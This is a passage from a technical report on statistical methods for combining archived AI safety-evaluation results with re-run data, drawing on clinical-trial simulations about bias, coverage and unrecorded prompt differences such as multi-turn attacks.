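The trial data determine how strongly the score relates to the outcome, so a useless score gets a coefficient near zero. *Improving Power in Randomized Controlled Trials with Time-to-Event Endpoints* (2026) explains that randomisation keeps the false-positive rate at its intended level in large samples, however much the historical patients differ from those in the trial. This protection gives regulators a reason to accept the method, and *Data fusion for efficiency gain in ATE estimation* (2024) reports that the European Medicines Agency has approved it.

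Schuler and colleagues show that the required sample size also falls to 1 − ρ² times that of an unadjusted analysis, where ρ is now the correlation between the score and the outcome. This formula assumes that the treatment and control groups are the same size and have the same outcome variance and the same ρ. Schuler and colleagues expect a good model to reduce the sample size by 10–30%.

For an Alzheimer's trial, they trained a model on 6,919 earlier patients, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.44 with the outcome. Under the simple formula, that would reduce the number of patients needed by about 19%. But the best single measurement in the same data had a correlation of 0.39, which would reduce the number by about 15% without a historical model. In their simulations, the model's predictions added almost nothing to ordinary adjustment when outcomes depended linearly on the patients'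 characteristics, or when the historical patients were too different from those in the trial.

*Powering RCTs for marginal effects with GLMs using prognostic score adjustment* (2025) identifies overestimating the model's accuracy as the largest risk specific to this method. A developer that re-runs 30% fewer prompts because it expects ρ² to be 0.3 will get a less precise estimate than planned if ρ² is really 0.04.

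PROCOVA is unnecessary when both models answer the same prompts, because each prompt has the same prognostic score for both models and the score cancels out of the difference. It could be useful in red-teaming, where what testers learn from attacking one model affects how they attack the second. Testers could randomly assign each planned attack to one of the two models and adjust for a score based on past attacks.

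### Discounting old results

PROCOVA and augmentation gain little because they never let the archive's safety rate count directly towards the estimate. Discounting does let it count, but at a reduced weight. Zhang and colleagues describe a fixed weight w between 0 and 1, which the analyst can choose to give the archive a particular effective sample size. After reweighting for prompt mix, the archive in the example has an effective sample size of about 5,120. With w = 0.08, it counts as about 400 prompts, the same as the re-run:

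(400 × 97.5% + 400 × 94.5%) / 800 = 96.0%

This average equals the new model's safety rate, so the new model's 1.5-point deficit disappears. Averaging also lowers the standard error of the earlier model's rate from 0.78 to 0.43 points, which makes the combined figure look more reliable than the re-run.

The weight that minimises mean squared error depends on the residual difference. If V_R and V_H are the variances of the re-run and historical estimates, the archive's best share of the total weight is

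V_R / (V_R + V_H + R²)

With the variances here, 0.61 and 0.14, the archive should get 81% of the weight if R is zero and 6% if R is 3.0 points. Equal weights are best only if R is about 0.7 points. Nobody knows R in advance, so choosing a fixed weight means guessing its value.

Bayesian statisticians usually express discounting as a prior, a probability distribution for the earlier model's rate before anyone sees the re-run. Zhu and colleagues review several kinds. A power prior raises the likelihood of the historical data to a power a₀ between 0 and 1:

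p(θ₀ | history) ∝ L(history | θ₀)^a₀ × p₀(θ₀)

where p₀ is a vague initial prior. With a₀ = 0.08, the archive counts as about 378 safe answers and 22 unsafe ones. Adding the 390 and 10 from the re-run gives 768 safe answers out of 800, or 96.0% again.

Dynamic methods reduce the archive's influence when it disagrees with the re-run. The simplest, test-then-pool, discards the archive if a significance test finds a difference between the two and otherwise combines the data. It would discard the archive here, but it would usually keep an archive biased by 1.5 points. An analyst can also treat a₀ as unknown and estimate it from the data. Zhu and colleagues find that this approach adapts poorly because the data contain little information about a₀.

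An elastic prior discounts the archived results according to how much they disagree with the re-run. The analyst chooses a function g that is close to 1 when the two results agree and close to 0 when they conflict, then divides the variance of the historical prior by g. If g is 0.1 for a three-point gap, the archive's share of the weight falls from 81% to about 30%, and the earlier model's estimated rate is 96.6%. If g is 0.01, the share is 4% and the estimate is 97.4%. The analyst has to decide how large a disagreement matters, ideally by running simulations before the re-run.

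The meta-analytic predictive prior is intended for several archives. It estimates how much the earlier model's rate has varied between past prompt sets and uses this to predict its rate on a new one. If the rate has ranged from 93% to 98%, the prior is wide and the estimate depends mostly on the re-run. A commensurate prior pulls the estimate of the current rate towards the historical one, by an amount that depends on the variance between data sources. With one archive and one re-run, the analyst has only two sources from which to estimate that variance, however many prompts each contains. Zhu and colleagues warn that the result is then highly sensitive to the analyst's initial assumptions.

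A robust version mixes an informative prior with a vague one, in case the archive is misleading. Suppose the analyst gives half the weight to a prior worth 378 safe and 22 unsafe answers, and half to a prior that treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After the re-run, the weight on the informative prior rises to about 79%, even though the archive and the re-run differ by three points. This happens because the vague prior covers so many implausible rates that it gives a result near 97.5% even less probability than the archive does. The combined estimate is 96.3%, which hides most of the new model's deficit. If the vague prior covers only rates from 90% to 100%, the weight on the archive falls to a little over a quarter and the estimate is 96.9%. A default that seems cautious can therefore lead to heavy borrowing from the archive when the plausible safety rates are close together.

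Zhu and colleagues argue that such a mixture isn't truly dynamic because its starting weight is fixed in advance. They describe a self-adapting alternative, the SAM prior, which sets that weight from the data by comparing how well agreement and conflict explain the results. Detecting the conflict still depends on the same 400 answers.

In a 2026 draft guidance on Bayesian methods, which Zhu and colleagues summarise, the FDA asks companies to specify and justify the prior in advance and to plan analyses of what happens if it conflicts with the new data. An AI developer that chose a fixed weight after seeing both results could report any difference from −1.5 points (no borrowing) to about +1.3 points (full borrowing).

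## Bias and precision of the methods in simulations and trials

In a real evaluation, nobody knows the earlier model's true safety rate on the current prompts, so a developer can't tell which method comes closest to it. Researchers who simulate a trial choose the true effect, so they can measure how far each method's estimate is from it. The published simulations are of trials with patients, and some of their rankings of the methods depend on the number of patients, which is far smaller than the number of prompts in most evaluations.

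### A simulation with a known answer

Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated a hybrid trial of 150 patients, randomly assigned 2:1 to a new treatment or a control. They added 100 external controls at half weight, so the external group counted as 50 patients, about as many as the trial's own controls. They generated 10,000 data sets for each setting.

In the setting most like a safety evaluation, the outcome is yes or no and depends on two normally distributed patient characteristics. Among external controls, each has a mean of −0.5 instead of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5 instead of 1. The true success rates are 60.0% for the new treatment and 49.1% for the control, a difference of 10.9 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues gave each method either correct models or wrong ones. The wrong outcome regression includes only straight-line effects and omits the true model's squared term and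 interaction between the two characteristics. The wrong propensity model omits the squared terms.

The table gives the errors in the estimated difference, in percentage points. A negative bias makes the new treatment look worse than it is. The last column combines bias and standard deviation.

| Method | Models | Bias | Standard deviation | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial's own controls only | none | 0.0 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
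| Augmentation | correct | 0.0 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Augmentation | wrong | 0.0 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Unadjusted pooling | none | −1.4 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| Propensity weighting | correct | +0.1 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Propensity weighting | wrong | −5.7 | 6.8 | 8.9 |
| G-computation | correct | 0.0 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| G-computation | wrong | −3.9 | 6.7 | 7.8 |
| Weighted regression | both correct | −0.1 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Weighted regression | only outcome model wrong | −0.1 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
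| Weighted regression | only propensity model wrong | −0.2 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Weighted regression | both wrong | −4.2 | 6.5 | 7.7 |

With a correct model, G-computation reduced the variance by 44%, as much as adding nearly 80% more patients would. Augmentation reduced it by only 13%. Weighted regression was almost unbiased when one of its two models was wrong, as expected of a doubly robust method.

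Adjusting with a misspecified model produced more bias here than not adjusting. Unadjusted pooling underestimated the true 10.9-point benefit by about an eighth, G-computation with the wrong model by more than a third, and propensity weighting with the wrong model by half. Unadjusted pooling was less biased because two errors in the raw data partly cancelled. In a version of the simulation with a continuous outcome, the linear terms make the external controls' average outcome 0.35 too low, the interaction lowers it by another 0.06, and the squared term raises it by 0.75. The external average is therefore 0.34 too high, and pooling at half weight biases the control mean by 0.17. A regression with only linear effects mainly corrects the downward error from the linear terms, which had offset part of the squared term's error, so the bias grows to 0.27.

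The same thing could happen with prompts. Suppose a new prompt set has more attacks, which makes it harder, but fewer long conversations, which makes it easier. If the two changes roughly cancel, the raw comparison is nearly fair, and adjusting for attacks alone would make it more biased. Still, leaving the archive unadjusted isn't a safe default. When Zhang and colleagues used one characteristic instead of two, the errors hardly cancelled, and unadjusted pooling was about as biased (−4.4 points) as weighted regression with both models wrong (−4.2).

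Even the wrong versions of G-computation and weighted regression have a lower mean squared error than the trial's own controls, because 50 control patients give such an imprecise estimate. This advantage would disappear in a trial about twice as large, since more patients reduce the variance but not the bias. Unadjusted pooling has a smaller bias and would keep its advantage until the trial was about 17 times as large. A set of 2,000 prompts is 13 times the size of this trial.

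### How often the intervals contained the truth

Zhang and colleagues also counted how often a nominal 95% interval contained the true difference. Augmentation did well in every setting, as did G-computation with a correct model and weighted regression with at least one correct model. Their coverage was between 93.9% and 95.7%. Without a correct model, G-computation and weighted regression did worse:

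| Outcome | Characteristics | G-computation, model wrong | Weighted regression, both models wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | one | 90.4% | 90.3% |
| Yes or no | two | 90.5% | 90.6% |
| Continuous | one | 68.7% | 63.9% |
| Continuous | two | 69.6% | 65.1% |

The 90% coverage figures mostly reflect how noisy yes-or-no outcomes are in a small trial, rather than low bias. Coverage depends on how large the bias is relative to the standard error. For weighted regression with both models wrong, the bias was about 0.65 standard errors in the two-characteristic yes-or-no case. In the one-characteristic continuous case, it was 1.6 standard errors and removed more than half of the true effect from the estimate.

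In a 2026 simulation, Zhang and colleagues made the external controls differ from the trial's controls in ways that plain G-computation doesn't account for. When they doubled the trial and the external group from 200 to 400 patients each, its bias stayed at 8.8 points and its coverage fell from 63.9% to 38.4%.

### Two trials re-analysed

The 2025 paper also applies the methods to two real trials, where the true effect is unknown but the disagreement between methods is visible.

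One non-inferiority trial compared a new microwave device for an enlarged prostate with an approved one in 200 men. On a symptom scale from 0 to 35, scores fell by an average of 12.1 points with the new device and 13.6 with the approved one, a difference of −1.5 points (95% interval −3.6 to 0.6).

The external controls were men who had received the approved device in an earlier trial, and their scores fell by 10.8 points. The gap between 10.8 and 13.6 is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002). Both trials required a starting score of at least 12, but the men in the newer trial had more severe symptoms at the start. People who enter a trial at their worst tend to improve whatever treatment they get (regression to the mean), so Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the starting score.

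| Method, external controls at half weight | Improvement with approved device | Difference (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Trial's own controls only | 13.6 | −1.5 (1.1) |
| Augmentation | 13.4 | −1.4 (0.9) |
| Unadjusted pooling | 12.2 | 0.0 (0.9) |
| Propensity weighting | 13.1 | −1.0 (0.8) |
| G-computation | 13.2 | −1.2 (0.7) |
| Weighted regression | 13.0 | −1.0 (0.7) |

Pooling without adjustment lowered the approved device's average by 1.4 points and made the two devices look identical. G-computation lowered it by 0.4 and weighted regression by 0.6, so the starting score accounts for more than half of the discrepancy but probably not all of it. If the largest acceptable deficit had been three points, the new device would have failed with the trial's own controls or with augmentation, and passed with any of the other four methods. A developer who wants to show that a new model is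 "no less safe" likewise has an incentive to choose a favourable method.

The other trial is the closest analogue of a rare safety failure. It tested zidovudine, an early HIV drug, in 193 patients with inherited clotting disorders. Within two years, 4.5% of patients on the drug (about four people) and 7.4% of those on placebo (about seven) had died or developed AIDS or a serious related illness. The difference of −3.0 points has a 95% interval from −9.8 to 3.9, so the trial doesn't show whether the drug works. The external controls were 404 placebo patients from another zidovudine trial, 8.9% of whom had the same outcome.

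Zhang and colleagues gave these patients a weight of 0.1, 0.25 or 0.5, so they counted as about 40, 101 or 202 patients. The table gives the estimated difference in failure rates, in percentage points, with its standard error in brackets. The estimate was −3.0 (3.5) with only the trial's own controls.

| Method | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.25 | Weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | −0.3 (2.9) | −0.3 (2.9) | −0.3 (3.0) |
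| Unadjusted pooling | −3.4 (2.9) | −3.7 (2.7) | −4.0 (2.6) |
| Propensity weighting | −3.1 (3.1) | −3.3 (2.7) | −3.4 (2.7) |
| G-computation | −1.3 (2.5) | −1.9 (2.3) | −2.1 (2.3) |
| Weighted regression | −0.5 (2.3) | −0.8 (2.2) | −1.1 (2.1) |

Weighted regression at half weight cut the standard error from 3.5 to 2.1, about as much as nearly tripling the size of the trial would. But the estimated benefit shrank by a larger proportion, so the evidence for the drug became weaker. The estimates also depended much more on the method than on the weight. Changing the weight never moved an estimate by more than 0.8 points, while estimates from different methods ranged from −0.3 to −4.0.

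Most of the disagreement between the methods comes from how they treat the drug group rather than the external controls. At half weight, G-computation and unadjusted pooling both put the placebo failure rate at 8.4%, but their estimated differences are −2.1 and −4.0 percentage points. G-computation and the other two outcome regression methods also adjust the drug group's results for age, race and immune cell count, which raises that group's failure rate from 4.5% to 6.3%. No external patient in this analysis took the drug, so the adjustment relies on a regression fitted to about four failures. An AI developer avoids this problem if the new model has answered every current prompt.

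### When similar patients have different outcomes

Conditional mean exchangeability holds throughout the 2025 simulation, so all the bias of the adjusted methods comes from misspecified statistical models. The simulation therefore doesn't test how the methods perform when a difference remains after adjustment.

Kotecha, Schwartz and colleagues (2024) also tested that case in *Leveraging external data in the analysis of randomized controlled trials*. Their simulated trials had 80 to 120 patients, usually 100 with 2:1 randomisation, and up to seven external data sets of 20 to 30 patients each. Four of their 12 scenarios were ideal for borrowing. In the other eight, they varied the mix of patients, the baseline success rate, the effects of patient characteristics or the form of the true model, and in some an unrecorded characteristic affected the outcome. They ran each scenario at least 10,000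 times and measured how often a trial showed a benefit from a treatment with no effect. The target for this false positive rate was 5%.

Kotecha and colleagues compared two analyses that ignored the external data with six methods that borrowed from it. The two that ignored it had false positive rates close to the intended 5% and about 80% power, the chance of detecting a real benefit. One of the borrowing methods, which they call propensity score weighting, is close to what Zhang and colleagues call weighted regression. Its false positive rate was 11% when the data sets had different baseline rates, and 13% when an unrecorded characteristic was more common in some data sets than in others. For a developer, a false positive would mean announcing that a new model is safer when it isn't, and under these conditions the method would lead to that mistake more than twice as often as intended.

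The same method had the lowest mean squared error in 11 of the 12 scenarios, because borrowing reduced the variance by more than it added in squared bias. But a developer who wants to avoid a false claim of safety should care more about the false-positive rate than about mean squared error.

A fixed-effects model gives each data set its own baseline rate, so the external patients only help to estimate how characteristics such as age affect the outcome. The model kept false positives near 5% in every scenario, but had almost no more power than the analyses without external data. Augmentation gains little for a similar reason.

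As a compromise, a random-effects model assumes that the baselines vary around a common average according to a normal distribution, and it borrows more when they appear to vary less. In an ideal scenario with one external data set, it raised power from 80% to 91%. Its false-positive rate was below 5.7% in 11 scenarios and 9% in the remaining one, where the trial had the highest baseline of four data sets and one external set was far below the rest. The low outlier pulled down the estimate for the trial's control group and made the new treatment look better than it was. The re-run in the main example suggests a bias in the same direction, since the earlier model did better on the current prompts than the archive predicted.

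These simulation results are weaker support for a developer with a single archive than they appear. The only scenario with one external data set was an ideal one, in which borrowing carried little risk. Every scenario with hidden differences had three external data sets, which gave the statistical model some information about how much baselines vary. With one archive and one re-run, it would have to estimate that variation from the single difference between them.

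Kotecha and colleagues then used real data on glioblastoma, a brain cancer. They drew 75 to 175 patients from the control arm of a large trial and randomly split them into a pretend treatment group and a control group. Because all the patients had received the same treatment, the true effect was zero. As external controls they used 16, 29 and 663 patients from three other sources. All the methods kept false positives at or below 6%. The borrowing methods other than fixed effects needed at most 95 patients to reach 80% power, while the analyses without external data needed more than 115.

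This success was partly luck, because patients in the largest external source survived slightly longer than similar patients in the trial, which made the pretend treatment look worse and prevented false positives. To check this, Kotecha and colleagues swapped the roles of the two largest data sets. The random-effects model was then biased by three points in favour of the treatment, but its false-positive rate stayed below 6%. They suggest the random-effects model for future glioblastoma trials. They advise against their weighting method and test-then-pool because both produced too many false positives in the simulations, although both did well on the glioblastoma data.

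Ran, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative Evaluation of Statistical Methods in Hybrid Controlled Trials*, tested propensity score and Bayesian methods using simulations and data from a heart failure trial, and also found that no single method was consistently best. *A Non-Parametric Sensitivity Analysis for Bounding Bias in Hybrid Control Trials* (2025) notes that methods generally can't greatly increase power without losing control of false positives.

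### From small trials to thousands of prompts

Zhang and colleagues recommend augmentation when avoiding bias matters most, and weighted regression when an analyst will accept some bias for precision. Their simulation supports this for a trial of 150 patients with success rates between 49% and 60%. A safety evaluation may have thousands of prompts and a safety rate of 97% or more, and these two differences partly offset each other.

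A regression error of a given size on the log-odds scale changes the predicted rate much less near 100% than near 50%. At a rate of 97% rather than 49%, the resulting bias in percentage points is about an eighth as large, while the standard error for the same sample size is about a third as large. The bias is therefore smaller relative to the standard error. But 40 times as many observations would reduce the standard error by a further factor of more than six. By a rough calculation, the coverage of weighted regression with both models wrong would then drop from 90.6% to about 71%. The simulations therefore probably understate the risk of borrowing in a large evaluation.

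The simulations also provide little evidence about rare failures, because their 50 control patients had about 25 failures between them. To produce 25 failures, the earlier model would need to answer about 830 prompts at a safety rate of 97%, and 25,000 at 99.9%. The HIV trial is better evidence of how regressions behave with only a handful of failures, but it is a single example and its correct answer is unknown.

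The normal distributions in the simulations also make overlap easy to achieve. In the 2025 simulation, the external controls are more spread out than the trial patients, so every kind of trial patient has many similar controls. With two characteristics, the correct odds weight is never more than about 2.7 times the average, whereas each of the eight long conversations in the earlier example needed a weight of 100. Unlike the simulated patients, prompts come in discrete categories and share templates. Neither simulation includes anything like a text embedding with hundreds of dimensions.

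Borrowing also has a stronger alternative in AI evaluation, the paired re-run. In the main example, pairing the two models' answers reduced the variance of the re-run comparison by about 45%, nearly the same as the reduction from correct G-computation in the simulation. Pairing required no assumption about the archive.

A developer can test the methods on its own data by adapting the glioblastoma procedure. The test uses one model's graded answers to two prompt sets from different years. The developer repeatedly draws prompts from the newer set and randomly splits them into two groups, one standing in for the new model and the other for the re-run control. The older set serves as the archive. The true difference between the two groups is zero, so any significant difference is a false positive. The test requires no new answers or grades, and the prompts have the real categories, templates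 and failure rates. The result applies only to the change between those two sets, so the developer should repeat the test with as many pairs of sets as it has.

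## Prompt differences that were not recorded

In the main example, the adjusted comparison with the archive put the new model 1.5 points ahead of the earlier one, and the re-run put it 1.5 points behind. Suppose the testers now read the old adversarial prompts and find the reason for the discrepancy. Half of the old prompts were multi-turn attacks, which are scripted conversations that work towards a harmful request over several messages, while all the current attacks are single messages. Both kinds had the label "adversarial", and nobody recorded the number of turns.

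| Adversarial prompts | Historical prompts | Earlier model safe | Current prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn | 800 | 768 (96%) | 1,000 |
| Multi-turn | 800 | 672 (84%) | 0 |
| All | 1,600 | 1,440 (90%) | 1,000 |

The earlier model is as safe on single-turn attacks as it was a year ago. If the re-run's rates are exact, the earlier model's safety rate on the current prompts is 0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 96% = 97.5%, and the true difference between the models is 96.0 − 97.5 = −1.5 points. The outcome regression predicted 90% for the adversarial prompts, which is six points too low. Those prompts are half of the set, so the adjusted comparison is biased by 0.5 × 6 = 3.0 points in the new model's favor.

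The unadjusted comparison, at −1.2 points, was much closer to the truth. Splitting it into the true difference, the effect of prompt-mix shift (M) and the residual difference (R) shows why:

−1.2 = −1.5 − 2.7 + 3.0

The current set has a larger share of attacks, but they are of an easier kind, and the errors from these two differences almost cancelled. Adjusting for the share of attacks removed only the first error, −2.7, and left the error from the easier attacks.

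Adjustment would have helped if the hidden change had been in the opposite direction. Suppose all the old attacks were single-turn and half of the new ones were multi-turn. The raw comparison would then make the new model look 3.9 points worse than it is, and the adjusted comparison would make it look 3.0 points worse. An analyst who has only the archive and the recorded labels can't tell which situation applies.

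In general, let q₁(x) and q₀(x) be the shares of current and historical prompts of kind x that have the hidden feature, and let d(x) be the change it makes to the earlier model's safety rate. If nothing else differs, then

R = Σ p₁(x) [q₁(x) − q₀(x)] d(x)

For the adversarial prompts, this is 0.5 × (0 − 0.5) × (−12) = +3.0 points.

If the testers kept the old prompts, they can count the turns now and add the counts to the regression. The archive's 800 single-turn attacks then give the correct estimate of 97.5%, with a standard error of about 0.35 points, slightly smaller than before. If they kept only labels and grades, they need another way to judge the bias.

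### How large the bias can be

Statisticians call this problem omitted variable bias. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* describes two ways it can arise with text. The missing variable may be outside the text, such as who wrote a prompt, or in the text but absent from its embedding. In the second case, an analyst who adjusts for the embedding may still fail to adjust for a feature that any reader would notice.

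The paper tests this on GPT-4.1, using competition mathematics problems that the model had probably seen in training and two sets of altered versions. The changes preserve the logic of the problems in the simple set but not in the hard set. The paper uses the original problems to estimate how well GPT-4.1 would do on the altered ones, with a doubly robust adjustment for the observable differences. The estimates were too optimistic for both sets, especially the hard one. Embeddings from older language models such as BERT showed almost perfect overlap between the original and the hard problems, despite their different logic. Good overlap in an embedding is therefore weak evidence that old and new prompts are alike.

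The paper also adapts a bound on the bias from econometrics:

|bias| ≤ ρ × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν

An analyst can calculate the last two terms from the data. In an archive of safety results, σ² is the average squared error of the outcome regression, and ν² is the average squared weight after rescaling the weights to average 1. The other terms describe the hidden features. C_Y² is the share of σ² that those features would explain, C_D² is the proportion by which they would increase ν², and ρ (here, its absolute value) is the correlation between the changes they would make to the predictions and to the weights.

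In the main example, σ is 0.161 and ν is 1.25. For the number of turns, C_Y² is 0.028, C_D² is 0.8 and ρ is 1, and the product is exactly 3.0 points. The number of turns explains less than 3% of the variation in grades that the recorded label leaves unexplained. Adding it to the regression would hardly improve individual predictions, but leaving it out reverses the comparison, because half of the old attacks are multi-turn and none of the new ones are.

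Someone who doesn't know about the multi-turn attacks can't calculate those values, but can use the values for a recorded feature instead. The paper suggests leaving out known features to see how much they matter. Leaving out the "adversarial" label here gives a C_Y² of 0.048 and a C_D² of 0.56. A hidden feature as strong as that label could cause a bias of up to 3.3 points, so the true difference could be between −1.8 and +4.8 points, even before allowing for sampling error. That range includes the right answer, but it also includes zero, so it doesn't show which model is safer. The range is also valid only if no hidden feature is stronger than the recorded one.

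*A Non-Parametric Sensitivity Analysis for Bounding Bias in Hybrid Control Trials* applies the same theory to trials that combine their own controls with external ones. It reports that the method reliably bounds the bias and can still improve precision, if researchers know roughly how strongly patients' characteristics affect the outcome and how distinguishable the two groups are.

### Testing exchangeability with a re-run

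With a re-run control, an analyst can test conditional mean exchangeability directly by comparing the earlier model's old and new results on prompts with the same labels. On adversarial prompts, it was safe on 96% of 200 in the re-run and 90% of 1,600 in the archive. The standard error of the gap is

√(0.96 × 0.04 / 200 + 0.90 × 0.10 / 1,600) = 1.58 points

The gap is therefore about 3.8 standard errors (z = 3.8). A common version of the test calculates the standard error assuming equal rates, which gives z = 2.75. Chance is an unlikely explanation in either version.

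Pooling the archive with the re-run barely corrects the earlier model's estimated safety rate, because the archive has eight times as many adversarial prompts as the re-run. The pooled rate on those prompts is 1,632 out of 1,800, or 90.7%. The earlier model's estimated rate on the current prompt mix rises only from 94.5% to 94.8%, and the new model still appears to be about 1.2 points safer.

Zhu and colleagues describe a "test-twice" procedure that compares the final estimates with and without external controls, and discards the external controls if the estimates differ significantly. Like any significance test, it can miss a bias that matters. An equivalence test instead requires evidence that the two sources are similar. The analyst chooses a margin in advance and pools the data only if a confidence interval for the gap between the earlier model's safety rates in the two sources lies entirely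 inside it. This is safer but hard to satisfy with a small re-run. If the earlier model had been safe on 90% of adversarial prompts in both sources, the 90% interval for the gap would be about ±3.7 points, so a re-run of this size could not show that the gap is less than three points.

### G-computation with variable selection

The archive is wrong about the earlier model's safety on adversarial prompts, but it may still be useful for ordinary ones. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues proposed a version of G-computation that borrows only the parts of the regression that agree with the trial's own controls. For the main example, the analyst fits one logistic regression to the re-run and the archive together:

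log[m / (1 − m)] = β₀ + β₁x + (1 − Z)(γ₀ + γ₁x)

As before, x marks adversarial prompts and Z marks current prompts. The β coefficients describe the earlier model on current prompts. The γ coefficients, which Zhang and colleagues call interactions, describe how the archive differs from this. γ₀ is zero because the rate on ordinary prompts is 99% in both sources, and γ₁ is about −0.98 because the archive's rate on adversarial prompts is lower.

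The adaptive lasso is then used to drop some of the interactions. It maximises the likelihood minus a penalty, λ Σ |γⱼ/γ̂ⱼ|, where γ̂ⱼ is the unpenalised estimate of γⱼ and the analyst chooses λ by cross-validation. Dividing by γ̂ⱼ penalises interactions with small unpenalised estimates more heavily, so the lasso tends to set these to exactly zero and keep the larger ones.

If the analysis drops γ₀ and keeps γ₁, the estimated rate for ordinary prompts comes from both the earlier results and the re-run, and the rate for adversarial prompts comes almost entirely from the re-run. The estimate for the earlier model is then 97.5%. Its standard error falls from 0.78 points with the re-run alone to about 0.70, a 20% reduction in variance. The reduction is modest because most of the uncertainty concerns the adversarial prompts, for which the earlier results add almost no information.

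Plain G-computation needs an outcome regression of the right form, but this version doesn't in large samples. As the data grow, the lasso drops only those interactions whose estimates would have settled at zero anyway. Dropping them doesn't change the curve m* that the regression approaches for current prompts, so m* is the same as it would be with the re-run alone. Logistic regression with an intercept makes the average prediction equal the average grade in the data that determine it. This gives

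E[m*(X) | re-run] = E[Y | re-run] = θ₀

As with augmentation, random selection gives m* the same average over all current prompts, so the estimate approaches θ₀ even if m* has the wrong shape. An unrecorded feature doesn't invalidate this argument, because it can only make some γ coefficients non-zero, and the lasso then keeps them.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on simulated trials with three patient characteristics, which gave four possible interactions, one for each characteristic and one for the overall level. They varied how many of the four were non-zero. With 200 trial patients, 200 external controls, a continuous outcome and one to three non-zero interactions, the method reduced the variance of the estimated treatment effect by about 20% compared with G-computation on the trial data alone. With a yes-or-no outcome, which is closer to a safety grade, the reduction in comparable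 cases was only about 10%.

Its intervals were also too narrow in the hardest yes-or-no case, where all four interactions were non-zero and there was nothing valid to borrow. Nominal 95% intervals contained the true control rate 89.0% of the time and the true difference 92.5% of the time. The bias was 0.9 points, compared with 8.8 points for plain G-computation in the same setting. With 400 patients per source, coverage improved to 93.4% and 94.1%.

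By a rough calculation, the smaller trials had about 100 control patients, of whom about 40 had the less common outcome. An earlier model that fails on 2.5% of prompts would have to be re-run on about 1,600 prompts to produce 40 failures. That is most of the current set, so the developer would have little reason to borrow earlier results. With the ten failures in the example, the lasso could easily drop γ₁ by mistake, which would bring back the pooled estimate and its false improvement.

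The HIV trial suggests how the method behaves with so few failures. With age, race and immune cell count as features, the method reduced the standard error of the difference in failure rates from 3.0 points to 2.3. It did so by dropping every interaction, so its results were identical to those of plain G-computation. Zhang and colleagues see this as effective use of the external data. But the trial's placebo group had only about seven failures, so the lasso had little chance of detecting a difference between the sources.

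When age and race were left out, the gain disappeared, and the standard error was 2.9 points with or without the external controls. The paper attributes this to a lack of null interactions, meaning that the lasso found nothing safe to borrow. In theory, the method should then agree with the trial-only analysis, but it estimated a placebo failure rate of 9.5%, compared with 6.5% from the trial alone, probably because the penalty also shrinks the interactions it keeps. So when a feature isn't recorded, the analyst can lose the benefit of the archive even though the archive still influences the estimate.

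Zhang and colleagues also note that real differences may be small but not zero. If the earlier model's true rate on ordinary prompts were 98.7% now and 99.0% in the archive, the lasso would almost certainly treat the two as equal. The resulting bias would be small, but their theory doesn't yet cover such cases.

### Borrowing individual results

Selective borrowing uses only the individual external controls that resemble the trial's own. In *Adaptive Data-Borrowing for Improving Treatment Effect Estimation using External Controls*, Yang, Li and Wu (2025) measure how much each external patient would change an outcome regression fitted to the trial's controls. They rank the patients by this influence score and borrow those with the lowest scores, choosing the number that gives the smallest estimated mean squared error. They estimate the bias component of that error as the distance from the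 trial-only result.

Yang and colleagues compare this method with an earlier one that uses the adaptive lasso to select patients. They say the lasso method uses only the average difference between the two sources for patients with given characteristics, so it may select outliers, and outliers can also distort its estimate of that average.

The table shows their results when the selective methods borrow 100 of the 800 external controls. The simulated trial has 100 controls of its own, and its outcome is a continuous score.

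| Method | Standard deviation | Distance from trial-only estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Trial's own controls only | 0.108 | none |
| All external controls | 0.091 | 0.095 |
| Lasso selection | 0.103 | 0.097 |
| Influence selection | 0.084 | 0.019 |

Influence selection cuts the variance by about 39% here, but only by about 8% in a second simulation with a nonlinear outcome. The last column measures agreement with the trial-only estimate, which has its own errors, so the column doesn't measure bias directly.

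Selecting safety grades by influence would make the earlier model look safer than it is. If the regression predicts that 96% of answers will be safe, a safe answer differs from the prediction by 0.04 and an unsafe one by 0.96. Among prompts with the same features, an unsafe answer would have 24 times the influence of a safe one. The method would borrow all 1,440 safe adversarial answers in the archive before any of the 160 failures. The check on mean squared error limits this bias but doesn't correct the ranking. Zhu and colleagues cite an extension of selective borrowing to yes-or-no outcomes, and say that comparable patients are hard to find with any such method when the trial has few controls.

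Analysts could avoid the problem if they selected prompts by their features and ignored the grades. This method could borrow the ordinary prompts and leave out the adversarial ones, as G-computation with variable selection does. But it could not keep the 800 useful single-turn attacks while leaving out the 800 multi-turn ones, because no recorded feature separates them.

### Sensitivity analysis without a re-run

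If the developer can't run the earlier model at all, no test of the archive is available. A sensitivity analysis instead asks how much hidden bias would change the conclusion. In the simplest version, which Zhu and colleagues describe, the analyst subtracts an assumed bias δ from the estimate and its interval:

τ̂(δ) = τ̂ − δ

The tipping point is the smallest bias for which the interval includes zero. In the main example, the adjusted difference is +1.5 points with an interval of about 0.4 to 2.6, so the tipping point is about 0.4 points. Correcting for a bias of 1.5 points would reduce the estimated improvement to zero. Correcting for a bias above 2.6 points, such as the actual bias of 3.0, would make the new model's estimated safety rate significantly lower than that of the earlier models.

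A tipping point is easier to judge when it is expressed as a change in the prompts. Half of the current prompts are adversarial, so a bias of 0.4 points requires the earlier model to be about 0.7 points safer on the new attacks than on the old ones. Multi-turn attacks lower its safety rate by 12 points, so a fall in their share of attacks from 50% to 44% would produce that difference. Few developers could rule out such a fall if nobody recorded which attacks were multi-turn. Enlarging the archive would narrow the interval and raise the tipping point, but never above 1.5 points.

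Zhu and colleagues also mention the E-value. It is the minimum strength of association that a hidden feature would need, both with the data source and with the outcome, to explain away the whole result. For a ratio of failure rates RR greater than 1, the standard formula is

E = RR + √[RR × (RR − 1)]

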